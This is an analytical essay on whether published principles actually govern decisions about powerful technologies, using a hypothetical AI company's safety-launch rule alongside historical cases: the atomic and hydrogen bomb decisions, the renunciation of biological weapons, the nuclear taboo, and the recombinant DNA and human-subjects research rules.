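# Do Stated Principles Govern Decisions About Powerful Technology?

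## What it means for a principle to govern a decision

Organisations that control powerful technologies often publish principles for them. Governments have declared when they would and would not use nuclear weapons, scientists have drawn up rules for dangerous experiments on viruses and genes, and companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models issue statements about safety. These principles concern decisions about whether to fund a line of work, build the technology, test it, release it, sell it to a particular buyer, restrict who may use it, or stop. A principle governs such a decision if the decision would probably have gone another way without it. This causal claim is hard to establish because an organisation can act in line with its principles for unrelated reasons.

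A principle is a general statement of what a body values or will not do, such as "AI should be safe by design". A commitment is narrower: it names a body and something that body will or will not do, so that outsiders can recognise a breach. The nuclear powers' "negative security assurances" are commitments, which *The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald 1999) describes as declarations that these states will not use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A policy is an organisation's standing instruction to its own people about a class of cases, such as who runs the safety test, what score counts as a failure, and who may sign off on an exception. A company can have a principle with no policy behind it, or a policy that its staff ignore. Sociologists of organisations call this separation decoupling.

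### Filter, weight, justification

The strictest use of a principle is to rule out options. *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (Nozick, 1991) describes principles as a filter that removes from consideration any action that would violate them, which saves a person the effort of calculating. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz had a more exact account, which *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) sets out. On Raz's view, a promise can supply both a reason to do the promised thing and a second-order reason, which he called exclusionary, "a reason not to act for reasons of a certain kind". A company that has promised to delay after a failed test should then not weigh the quarter's revenue against the risk, because the promise excludes revenue from the decision.

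Neither account makes the bar absolute. In Heuer's example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch gives way when an elderly relative urgently needs help. Nozick allows someone who finds no good enough action among the remaining options to reconsider the excluded ones. This is a large concession for companies, because the permitted options look worst when a rival is ahead.

More often a principle is one consideration among several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) calls such a reason *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts in favour of an act but other reasons may outweigh it. For example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, and the fact that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to. In *The Model of Rules*, Dworkin (1967) distinguishes principles from rules by their weight. A valid rule settles the cases it covers, while a principle favours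 an answer but can be outweighed by another principle. So a board that weighs safety against revenue and then launches a product has not necessarily ignored safety. But outsiders see only the launch, so they can't tell whether safety was narrowly outweighed or hardly counted.

People also cite principles for decisions they have already made. In *Taking Riggs Seriously*, a lecture on legal reasoning, Waldron (2025) observes that citing a principle makes an argument look much better; principles "sparkle like jewels" among the duller texts and precedents. Lawyers disagree about whether having to cite a principle constrains anyone. Mark Tushnet argued that it does not, because a judge who dislikes the result of an established principle can always find some feature that distinguishes the present case. Nozick replied that distinguishing the case only permits the result the judge wants, and that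 to support it she needs a new principle. That principle must be plausible in itself and fit most of the old cases, the present one and the obvious hypothetical ones, and such principles are hard to find. This is a good reply about judges, but it has less force for a company, which seldom has to reconcile this year's explanation with last year's.

### Why good conduct proves little

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the reasons that favour an act from the reasons that motivate the person who performs it. In its example, a corrupt finance minister introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she does so because her husband's low-sugar drinks company will profit. The tax would be the same whichever reason motivated her, and so, presumably, would her speech about children's health. Someone who knew only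 about the speech and the tax would report that her principle and practice agreed.

Scholars of treaties have met the same problem. In the early 1990s, a group of them found that states mostly keep their agreements with little enforcement, and concluded that enforcement matters less than people had assumed. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that states choose which treaties to sign. In their example, a school board member counts mistakes at orchestra concerts in two districts. Her own district has cut rehearsals by 75%, yet its orchestras make as few mistakes as the other district's. She decides that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestras may have switched to easier music.

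On this argument, one needs to know the "depth" of an agreement, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues model a tariff deal between two countries that both start from tariffs of 100%. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. A threat to suspend cooperation for two periods can sustain a cut of 5%, but even a threat to suspend it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. A good record of keeping shallow promises is therefore poor evidence that states will keep deep ones.

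Suppose a company has a rule to delay a launch whenever the product fails a safety test. Of its 20 products, 17 pass and launch on time. Three fail, and the company delays one but launches the other two anyway. It has kept its rule in 18 of 20 launches, or 90%. Conflict cases are the decisions in which following a principle means giving up something the decider wants. If every delay would have required such a sacrifice, the three failed tests are the conflict cases, and the company kept its rule in one of them, or 33%.

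The 90% compliance score is close to worthless as evidence. A company that never delayed a launch would still score 17 out of 20, or 85%, so the rule can affect only the remaining 15 percentage points. With 197 passes, three failures and one delay, the score rises to 99%, even though the company still delays only one of the three launches that failed the safety test. Making the test easier to pass also raises the score. Published compliance scores can have the same flaw if they combine easy promises with hard ones.

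The 33% figure is also weak because it rests on only three events. Treating them as independent draws from a fixed tendency to comply gives a standard 95% confidence interval for that tendency of about 1% to 91%. With so few events, the rate matters less than how each decision was reached.

### Four tests for a conflict case

The first check is whether the principle conflicted with the decider's interest. If it did not, the case doesn't count as evidence. Tannenwald chose her cases in roughly this way. Fear of retaliation can explain why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use nuclear weapons on each other after the late 1950s, so she looked for the effect of a moral prohibition in wars where the enemy could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. The same check can change the result in the 20-launch example. If the one delayed product was already running late for other reasons, delaying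 it did not conflict with the company's interest, and the company followed its principle in neither of the two real conflicts.

The trouble with this test is that "interest" can be defined too broadly. Delay protects a company's reputation and keeps regulators calm, and a determined sceptic can find some such advantage behind any decision after the fact. Interests also depend partly on norms. Tannenwald points out that supposedly material factors may matter politically only because a norm came first. Similarly, an unsafe launch drives customers away only if they already think such launches are wrong. The best safeguard is to name the loss at stake (sales, a contract, a lead) before looking at what the company did.

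The next kind of evidence is the record of the deliberation. Minutes, memos or testimony may show whether anyone raised the principle, and whether they did so before the choice or only afterwards. This timing is the best available way to tell whether people weighed the principle or used it to justify a decision they had already made. But governments classify their records, companies keep theirs private, and what becomes public is often what somebody chose to release. A principle's absence from the minutes is also ambiguous, because if everyone has already ruled out an option, the minutes won't mention it.

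When people have mixed motives, even a full and honest record may not show which reason they acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who vacuums the house early both because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. A person can recognise both reasons and act on only one of them. Managers who delay a product that is both unsafe and full of bugs are in the same position, and they may not know which problem led them to delay it. Either reason might also have been enough alone, in which case the principle was sincere but made no difference to the decision.

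A company can avoid breaking a rule by rewriting it first, so one test is whether the wording survived the pressure. That pressure tends to come late. Nozick draws on the psychologist George Ainslie, who argued that people discount future rewards along sharply bowed curves, so their preferences reverse as a small reward gets close. Suppose a reward's present value is its size divided by one plus the delay in months. A reward of 50 due in 10 months is worth 4.5 today, and a reward of 100 due in 15 months is worth 6.3, so the person prefers the larger one. Nine months later, the values are 25 and 14.3, and the person prefers the smaller one. Nozick thinks the earlier preference deserves more respect, because the period of temptation is short and the person usually regrets giving in. A company is not a single mind, so this is only an analogy, but it fits a promise that managers make a year before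 a launch and regret during launch week.

A principle's survival is weak evidence that it governs decisions if its wording was too vague to constrain anyone. Revising a principle can also reflect what an organisation has learned rather than a retreat. Nozick notes that the more finely people tune a principle to circumstances, the harder it is for others to check that they are following it, while a very coarse principle gives results that nobody wants. A company that replaces a coarse rule with a finer one may therefore be both improving its judgment and escaping scrutiny.

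The last test is whether a breach brought a sanction, such as a fine, a dismissal, a loss of funding or a public rebuke. This test cannot be applied where no breach has come to light, and outsiders may never hear of a private reprimand. Some scholars doubt that punishment is the right thing to look for. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues criticise, attribute most treaty violations to ambiguous terms, limited capacity and changes outside anyone's control, and they prefer consultation to punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that consultation may be enough for shallow agreements but deny that it is enough for deep ones.

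Sanctions also interfere with the test of interest. Once a penalty is heavy and certain, keeping the promise is in the company's interest, so the principle and the interest no longer conflict. The principle then governs through whoever enforces it. The public may well be better off with enforcement than relying on a company's convictions, but a well-enforced rule will produce few cases that show whether a company acts from conviction.

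### Principles that work before a conflict arises

A list of launches can understate how much a rule governs a company's decisions, because it omits designs that were dropped earlier to comply with the rule. Suppose a company delayed a launch in only one of the three cases where its safety rule conflicted with sales. A sceptic would conclude that the rule has little influence. But if the company's engineers had already dropped five designs that would have sold well, because they knew the designs would fail the safety test, then the company followed the rule in six of eight conflicts, or 75%.

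Tannenwald, writing about nuclear weapons, argues that norms "shape realms of possibility" rather than determine outcomes. The nuclear taboo separates "weapons of mass destruction" from "conventional" weapons, which officials regard as usable, and it increases the number of forums in which a leader would have to defend a nuclear strike. She also notes that fixing attention on one class of weapon may shield others from criticism. A company's well-known rule about failed tests could likewise draw attention away from hazards for which the company has no test.

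Published principles may have other early effects. They may attract staff who believe in them and will object when managers depart from them. This is plausible, but nothing said so far shows how often it happens or how long the effect outlasts staff turnover. Published principles also give critics a standard. Nozick observes that announcing a principle makes its conditions explicit, so others can detect deviations more easily, and this matters most to those who deal repeatedly with many people. Even a principle that a company adopted for show can serve as a standard, because an employee or a journalist may quote it back years later.

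If principles do work in these ways, the conflicts that remain visible are a biased sample, because they are the ones where the temptation was strong enough to overcome everything else. A rate of 33% among them would therefore understate the principle's effect.

A sceptic, however, can explain few conflicts and high compliance in another way. Both would occur if a principle had ruled out the dangerous options early, but also if the company had picked a principle that never required it to give anything up. Tannenwald concedes that the causes of "nonevents" are notoriously hard to establish, and in a 2005 article she set out the rival reading of her own case, in which any tradition of non-use reflects the interests of the most powerful nuclear states. The sceptic also gets some support from the survey experiment in *Atomic Aversion*, which found that the American public has only a weak aversion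 to using nuclear weapons and that its attitudes depend largely on military usefulness. This is evidence against the idea that the public finds nuclear use unthinkable, but it is weaker evidence about officials, who have allies and colleagues to answer to.

The claim of early influence therefore needs its own evidence, and the idea of depth suggests where to look. Downs and colleagues propose roughly estimating what states would have done without a treaty from either the situation when they signed it or the trend in the years before. For a company, comparable evidence would be projects its staff dropped once the principle was in force, products that similar rivals without the principle went on to sell, and people who joined or resigned over the text. If none of these turns up, early influence remains possible, but a defender of the principle cannot treat it as established.

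## Principle and strategy in decisions on nuclear and biological weapons

Governments have released many of their files on mid-twentieth-century weapons decisions, so outsiders can follow those deliberations more closely than those at most companies. The United States made three of these decisions in the face of stated objections to the weapon. It decided to drop the atomic bomb in 1945 and to develop the hydrogen bomb in 1950, but it gave up biological weapons in 1969.

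### The atomic bomb

In early May 1945, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, with President Truman's approval, formed an Interim Committee of senior officials. According to OSTI's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, a US Energy Department history, the committee was to recommend "the proper use" of atomic weapons in wartime and a policy for afterwards. This wording implies that the weapons would be used in some way. The members included James Byrnes, who represented Truman; the Under Secretary of the Navy, Ralph Bard; and three leading science administrators, Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Karl Compton. Four leaders of the Manhattan Project, which secretly built the bomb, advised them as a Scientific Panel: Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. The Nuclear Museum notes that the panel also served to appease project scientists unhappy about military use.

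On 6 June 1945, Stimson briefed Truman on a consensus that the committee had reached a week earlier (Atomic Archive, *The Manhattan Project*). The best-known dissent, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), is dated five days after the briefing. It came from the Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and argued against a surprise attack on Japan.

Much of the reasoning in the Metallurgical Laboratory's *Report of the Committee on Political and Social Problems* (1945) is strategic, though people often remember the report as a moral protest. It argues that the United States could not keep the bomb to itself for more than a few years and that an arms race was certain without international control. In a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2011), it adds that even people who thought such control hopeless had a reason to delay using the bomb, because the race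 would start with the first use and every month of delay would lengthen the American lead. The scientists wanted the government to treat the bomb as a problem of "long-range national policy rather than military expediency" (quoted in Vaynman, 2005). The argument in June 1945 was therefore largely between two strategies, one for ending the war and one for the decades after it.

The Scientific Panel answered on 16 June in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). It reported that some fellow scientists favoured a purely technical demonstration, while others favoured the military use most likely to bring surrender. The panel sided with the second group: "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use." It stated its own principles, an obligation to save American lives and a wish to improve international relations, and recommended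 telling Russia, France and China about the weapon first. The four men then disclaimed any special competence in political or military problems, which is odd because their firm recommendation rested on a political judgment that no demonstration was likely to end the war.

On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed with the panel. It wanted the bomb used as soon as possible, without warning, on a war plant surrounded by other buildings. According to Atomic Archive, its only conclusion about informing allies was that Truman should mention a new kind of weapon when he went to Berlin in July. Bard soon had second thoughts and asked for a warning to Japan.

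Leo Szilard, a physicist who had served on Franck's committee, then tried an openly moral appeal. In *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, Szilard (1945) described it as "based on purely moral considerations", but expected that expediency might largely decide the matter. In *A Petition to the President of the United States*, Szilard (1945) and 69 co-signers asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw the petition before Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Szilard Petition*.

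If Truman had read it, he could have claimed to comply. The Allies published surrender terms at Potsdam on 26 July and Japan rejected them, though the terms did not mention the atomic bomb or say what would happen to the emperor. In a note held by the Truman Library, Truman later described these events as giving Japan "a chance to stop the war".

This case clearly passes the first of the four tests for a conflict case, because officials believed that holding back would lead to more American deaths. The record of deliberation shows that advisers heard and rejected the strategic objection, while the moral petition never reached the two men it was meant for. The wording of the relevant principle had already stopped restraining American bombing. President Roosevelt publicly appealed to the warring powers in September 1939 not to bomb civilians, but in March 1945 American aircraft burned much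 of Tokyo. In July Truman wrote in his diary that the atomic bomb's target would be military and "not women and children". The formula about a war plant made that description easier to believe. Nobody faced a sanction.

Stimson struck Kyoto from the target list because it was a religious and cultural centre, and this restriction did hold. But he also wrote in his diary that he feared destroying the city would embitter the Japanese and push them towards the Soviet Union, so even this decision had a strategic reason as well as a principled one.

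### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, American officials had to decide whether to pursue the "super", a bomb that would use a fission explosion to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The US Atomic Energy Commission consulted its panel of outside scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer. The panel, the General Advisory Committee (1949), estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, and saw no limit to its explosive power except the difficulty of delivering it. All eight members present opposed an all-out programme. The ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written to Oppenheimer that he could not conclude that the country should hold back. The committee still supported atomic weapons. Its report urged more work on tactical ones and expressed dissatisfaction with the scale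 of production of fissionable material.

Its members disagreed about what kind of promise to make. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, argued in a majority annex that the dangers to mankind "wholly outweigh any military advantage". They wrote that the super might become a weapon of genocide and that nobody should ever produce it. Fermi and Isidor Rabi used stronger language in a minority annex, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They thought it wrong "on fundamental ethical principles" to begin developing it.

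The committee members who condemned the weapon in more absolute terms favored a more conditional promise not to build it. The majority weighed its drawbacks against its benefits and then recommended an unqualified commitment never to build it. Fermi and Rabi seemed to rule it out whatever the benefits, yet they wanted the United States to invite other nations to join a pledge, and the committee's report describes their preferred commitment as conditional on the Soviet response. A Soviet refusal would not have made the bomb any less evil. Their position is coherent only if the wrong lay partly in going first, or if they thought an evil weapon could still be necessary against an enemy who had it, and they did not say which they meant.

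Both annexes also relied on a military estimate that if the Soviet Union built and used a super, the United States could retaliate adequately with its stock of ordinary atomic bombs. The United States would therefore lose little by renouncing the super, which made the moral case easier to accept but also easier to attack. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, complained of "horror-inspired logic" in a letter in the State Department's published records. He asked why the super should be singled out if it could do no more than existing weapons. Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, made a related point in Atomic Archive's *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, noting that scientists had called the atomic bomb superlatively destructive too, and that some of the present objectors had sat on the Scientific Panel of 1945.

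One answer to McMahon's question is that a weapon can add little to deterrence but greatly increase the number of civilians who die if deterrence fails. This answer requires officials to treat those deaths as important in their own right, and few of the papers that reached Truman treated them that way.

The Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against developing the hydrogen bomb. In the commission's memorandum to the president, *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, Lilienthal (1949) argued mainly that the programme would not make the country stronger and would undercut its policy for peace. Henry Smyth, another commissioner, added that a decision to refrain was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Gordon Dean replied that renunciation would give the Soviet Union a potential monopoly. He and Strauss proposed a secret approach to Moscow about arms control and, if that failed, development.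 Yet all five had assumed that the Russians could probably build the bomb in about the time the United States would need.

The objectors' case suffered most from the premise that American choices would not affect the Soviet programme. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) called sole Soviet possession "intolerable" and denied that American restraint would prevent other countries from developing the weapon. They mentioned "social, psychological and moral objections" in one line, to say that military considerations "decisively outweigh" them. The committee's majority had also doubted American influence on Moscow, arguing that building the hydrogen bomb would not deter the Russians from building one. Once both sides accepted the premise, the remaining question was whether the country could tolerate being without the weapon if its enemy had one, and the generals had more authority on that than the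 physicists.

History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* reports that Truman complained of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", but judges that he had little real doubt about the outcome. A State Department aide recalled that Truman asked at the final meeting whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, was told they could, and decided within minutes. The Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) said that work would continue in keeping with "our program for peace and security" until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Lilienthal had cited the same policy of peace as a reason to refuse.

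This is the best documented of the three decisions. People raised principles with the president early and in writing, but they lost. The government never proposed to Moscow the pledge that Fermi and Rabi wanted, so nobody learned whether a promise between the two rivals was possible. Andrei Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or for stupidity. If so, the conditional pledge would have failed as well. But Herbert York, a former weapons scientist, concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the committee's opposition had been basically correct, because America's large fission arsenal would have protected the country while it caught up.

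Oppenheimer, an objector, was the only person penalised. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that at his security hearing in 1954, the government's lawyer made him concede that the majority annex opposed the programme itself and not just a crash effort. The Atomic Energy Commission then withdrew his clearance. It said it was judging his character and associations, not his advice on the bomb, but any scientist thinking of objecting to the next weapon would have noticed that he was questioned about that advice.

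### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. Unlike the minority in 1949, he did not make his position conditional on Soviet actions. He said that mankind already carried in its own hands too many of the seeds of its own destruction. From the speech alone, he seems to have ended the weapons programme on principle.

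The deliberations behind Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons, however, suggest strategic reasons. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker, 2002) traces the decision to a review that Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird requested in spring 1969. The reviewers found that biological weapons acted slowly, depended on the weather and might infect friendly troops, and that nuclear weapons already deterred the attacks a biological arsenal was meant to deter. Some advisers added that American research was showing poorer countries how to build a cheap weapon of mass destruction, which a nuclear power had every reason to discourage. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive capability, but few others in the government fought for one. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying in private that the country would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

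The decision therefore only weakly passes the first test, whether the decider gave up something it wanted. Moral revulsion was real and had public support, particularly after an accident with nerve gas killed thousands of sheep in Utah in 1968, but Nixon gave up little that his own advisers valued. The military later argued that the wording let it keep producing toxins, which are poisons made by organisms, if it classed them as chemicals. In February 1970 Nixon renounced toxins however they were made. In 1975 a Senate inquiry uncovered a small but clear case of decoupling. A Central Intelligence Agency official had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin in defiance of the order.

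The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, turned the American decision into a commitment for all its members. They promised never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The treaty set up no inspection body. A state that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's sponsors, had a veto.

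The Soviet government enlarged its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012) describes Biopreparat, a network of civilian institutes that the leadership created in the early 1970s as cover for military work. It grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach of the convention only in 1992, after a senior scientist had defected to Britain. Another defector, Ken Alibek, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

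The real conflict between principle and strategy was on the Soviet side, because Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons. They violated the Biological Weapons Convention for about twenty years and faced almost no consequences. The United States gave up a whole class of weapons without waiting for its rival, which the Joint Chiefs of 1949 would have thought reckless. It did not restart its offensive programme even after publicly raising its suspicions about Sverdlovsk in 1980. But it kept its nuclear arsenal throughout, so its restraint does not show that a government would give up a weapon it thought decisive. The decision to build the hydrogen bomb suggests that it would not.

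### The nuclear taboo

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, even in wars that nuclear powers lost. Tannenwald attributes this to a moral prohibition that developed after Hiroshima, and she traces its growth by comparing American decisions about Japan, Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. In 1945 hardly anyone in authority thought that using the bomb needed special justification. By 1953 President Eisenhower and his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, were telling the National Security Council that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Because both men wanted to remove the inhibition, their remarks are good evidence that it existed.

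American leaders during the Korean War may not have felt the prohibition on nuclear weapons themselves. They worried about how allies and the public would react, so the norm was one practical consideration among several. Few targets suited the bomb, the stockpile was needed for Europe, and the Soviet Union might have come to China's aid. Restraint in Vietnam and the Gulf War is also poor evidence of a taboo, because nuclear weapons would have been of little military use. In 1967 four scientists who advised the Pentagon studied tactical nuclear weapons on purely military grounds and found little use for them, partly because American bases would make better targets than guerrillas in a forest if the enemy replied in kind. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the Gulf War, recalled a staff study which found that destroying one Iraqi division in the desert would take a considerable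 number of small nuclear weapons.

An experiment can separate the two explanations by changing the weapon's usefulness and keeping everything else the same. Press, Sagan and Valentino did this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Several hundred American adults, selected by the polling firm YouGov to represent the population, read a mock news story about an al-Qaeda nuclear weapons laboratory in Syria. The president could destroy it with a conventional or a nuclear strike, and the story gave the same civilian death toll for both. About 19% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both had a 90% chance of success, and just over half preferred it when the conventional strike had only a 45% chance.

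Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested a choice closer to the one the United States faced in 1945. Their respondents, again a YouGov sample, read that Iran had attacked an American warship and that the war that followed had stalled. The United States could march on Tehran, which would kill 20,000 American soldiers, or bomb the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. About 56% preferred a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 48% preferred one that would kill two million. About two-thirds supported a conventional attack that would kill 100,000. The small gap of roughly ten points between the conventional and nuclear attacks with the same death toll is a rough measure of how much the word "nuclear" itself put people off.

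Defenders of the taboo have several replies. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, reran the Iran experiment and found that support fell when respondents first had to consider whether the attack was legal. Real decisions usually involve lawyers, allies and subordinates who raise such questions. The experiments also presented the nuclear option as one of two respectable plans and stated its chance of success or its results in advance. If the taboo works mainly by keeping that option out of the briefing, as Tannenwald's account implies, the survey removes much of its effect before the respondent answers.

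*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) provides evidence about leaders rather than the public, drawn from declassified records of war games that American officials and experts played during the Cold War. The players were much more reluctant to use nuclear weapons than the survey respondents, but their reasons included escalation, reputation and the danger of setting a precedent as well as ethics. This is consistent with a norm that makes leaders more reluctant to order nuclear use. Neither the games nor the history since 1945 settles whether leaders would still give weight to that norm with 20,000 of their own soldiers' lives at stake.

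## How rules for biological research became binding, and where they failed

While states were joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors, American biologists accepted rules for civilian research, with local committees and penalties. Enforcement was easier because one agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), paid for much of the work and could stop paying.

### Recombinant DNA and the power of the grant

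In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford and his student Janet Mertz planned to splice a monkey virus to a bacterial virus and put the result into bacteria. A colleague phoned Berg to dissuade him, fearing that the bacteria might spread harmful genes, and Berg dropped the experiment, according to *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history Cook-Deegan wrote for President Clinton's bioethics commission.

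In July 1974 a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists everywhere to hold back too. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974) called for them to defer two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself. Laboratories grew these molecules in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria. The signatories admitted that they had little data on the danger and that a pause might keep them from doing worthwhile experiments.

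Their request was specific enough for anyone to recognise a breach. It was also a sacrifice for signatories such as Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the method and were asking themselves to stop while they led the field. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that scientists universally observed the pause, and Cook-Deegan knows of no violation. But the pause lasted only seven months for most experiments, and everyone expected it to end.

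The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. About 150 people attended, including 16 reporters who had agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. The scientists decided that most experiments could go ahead if the containment matched the estimated risk. Containment could be physical, such as a sealed laboratory, or biological, such as a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the day the conference closed, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the conference's draft conclusions as interim rules for federally funded research. NIH published full Guidelines in 1976.

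The Guidelines had force because NIH made them a condition of its grants. Each university had to set up a biosafety committee to approve experiments in advance, and NIH could suspend or end a grant if a scientist went ahead without approval. By 1980 the rules also covered privately funded recombinant DNA work at any institution that NIH supported.

An early breach shows that scientists took the rules seriously, even though the rules worked awkwardly. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco, became the first person to clone a mammalian gene, the rat insulin gene. He used a carrier molecule that the NIH committee had approved but the NIH director had not yet certified, and he apparently did not know that these were separate steps. After his laboratory chief spoke to NIH, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified carrier that was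 technically less safe. His superiors announced the result in May without mentioning the breach, which became public only when *Science* reported it in September. A judge in a later patent case questioned the findings of the official investigations.

NIH could not enforce its Guidelines on companies it did not fund. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA over a few years, but none became law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the Guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, and elsewhere companies mostly followed them voluntarily. Cook-Deegan attributes the general compliance to concern about the hazards and fear that a breach would turn the public against the whole field. NIH also relaxed the rules several times as the feared hazards failed to appear. Compliance stayed high partly because the rules came to demand less, which Downs and colleagues would call a shallower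 agreement. Cook-Deegan suspects that scientists would have broken more burdensome or scientifically doubtful rules more often.

Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), broke the rules deliberately. He hoped to treat inherited blood diseases by inserting healthy genes into patients' cells. In May 1979 he asked UCLA's human-subjects committee to approve a plan for patients with sickle cell disence, and a year later it had not decided. In July 1980 he treated two patients who had thalassaemia, another inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. The Israeli reviewers, after asking UCLA and NIH whether his proposal came under the NIH Guidelines, had approved a version without recombinant DNA. Cline used recombinant genes anyway, and later said that they were more likely to work and added no risk.

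NIH withheld $162,283 from one of Cline's grants and required special approval for his future work on human subjects or recombinant DNA. It also sent its report on the case to the people who would judge his next applications. Cline complained that UCLA's reviewers were slow and lacked expertise. In *UCLA School of Medicine*, the Departmental Appeals Board (1982) replied that a faulty review would not excuse him for evading it, and that he could not justify himself afterwards by saying that nobody had been in danger.

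Cline had paid for the experiments partly with non-federal money and carried them out abroad. The rules still applied to him because his university took federal grants, whereas a scientist at a privately funded company could have ignored them. He also resigned an administrative post, and Cook-Deegan judges that the main damage was to his reputation. The government punished Cline for breaking a rule, whereas in 1954 it had punished Oppenheimer after he objected to a weapon.

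### What Asilomar left out

Critics of Asilomar say the scientists chose a question that suited them. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety. Molecular biologists were the experts on that subject, and their answer allowed most of their work to resume. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. *CRISPR Democracy* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2015) argues that treating genetic engineering as a problem of technical risk shut the public out of decisions about its purposes.

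The narrow agenda did have an advantage, because experiments could show whether weakened bacteria survived outside the laboratory, and NIH could revise its rules based on the results. Nothing similar happened with research on human fetuses, which Congress first restricted in 1974 and was still debating two decades later. Cook-Deegan points out that the fetal dispute was about moral status, which no experiment could measure.

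But Cline's experiments revived the omitted question about altering human beings. The Guidelines dealt with escaping organisms and were poorly suited to deciding when a doctor might put new genes into a patient. A month before the experiments, Protestant, Catholic and Jewish leaders had written to President Carter that no agency was overseeing genetic engineering adequately. NIH's advisory committee set up a working group on human gene therapy in 1984, and the resulting guidance contained more than 100 questions for researchers to answer. The critics are therefore right that the scientists controlled the agenda, but the process did later cover some of what the scientists had left out, though only after Cline had experimented on patients.

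### From the Belmont principles to a review board

Cline's more serious offence was breaking the rules on human subjects. Those rules owed much to a scandal in 1972, when journalists revealed that the US Public Health Service had for decades withheld treatment from hundreds of Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama. Congress responded in 1974 by creating a national commission on research ethics. The commission's *Belmont Report*, published in 1979, set out three principles: respect for persons, beneficence (doing good and avoiding harm) and justice.

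The commissioners tied each principle to a requirement for researchers. Respect for persons required informed consent, beneficence required an assessment of risks and benefits, and justice required fair selection of subjects. Federal regulations made these into conditions of approval. Under the Common Rule, the version that more than a dozen agencies adopted in 1991, an institutional review board may approve a study only if its risks are reasonable in relation to its expected benefits, its subjects are selected equitably, and its investigators will seek consent. A board member who thinks that researchers chose prisoners merely because they are easy to recruit can cite the selection requirement and refuse approval. AI principles later drew on the same medical tradition.

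Federal rules already required the boards in 1974, before the principles gave them common standards. Cook-Deegan believes researchers have absorbed these standards so well that there are many experiments they never propose, even though the data would be interesting. If so, the rules work mostly before any conflict arises, though this is his judgment and is not based on a count of abandoned projects. He also sees a weakness in local review, because a university committee may find it hard to refuse a star researcher who brings in money and publicity.

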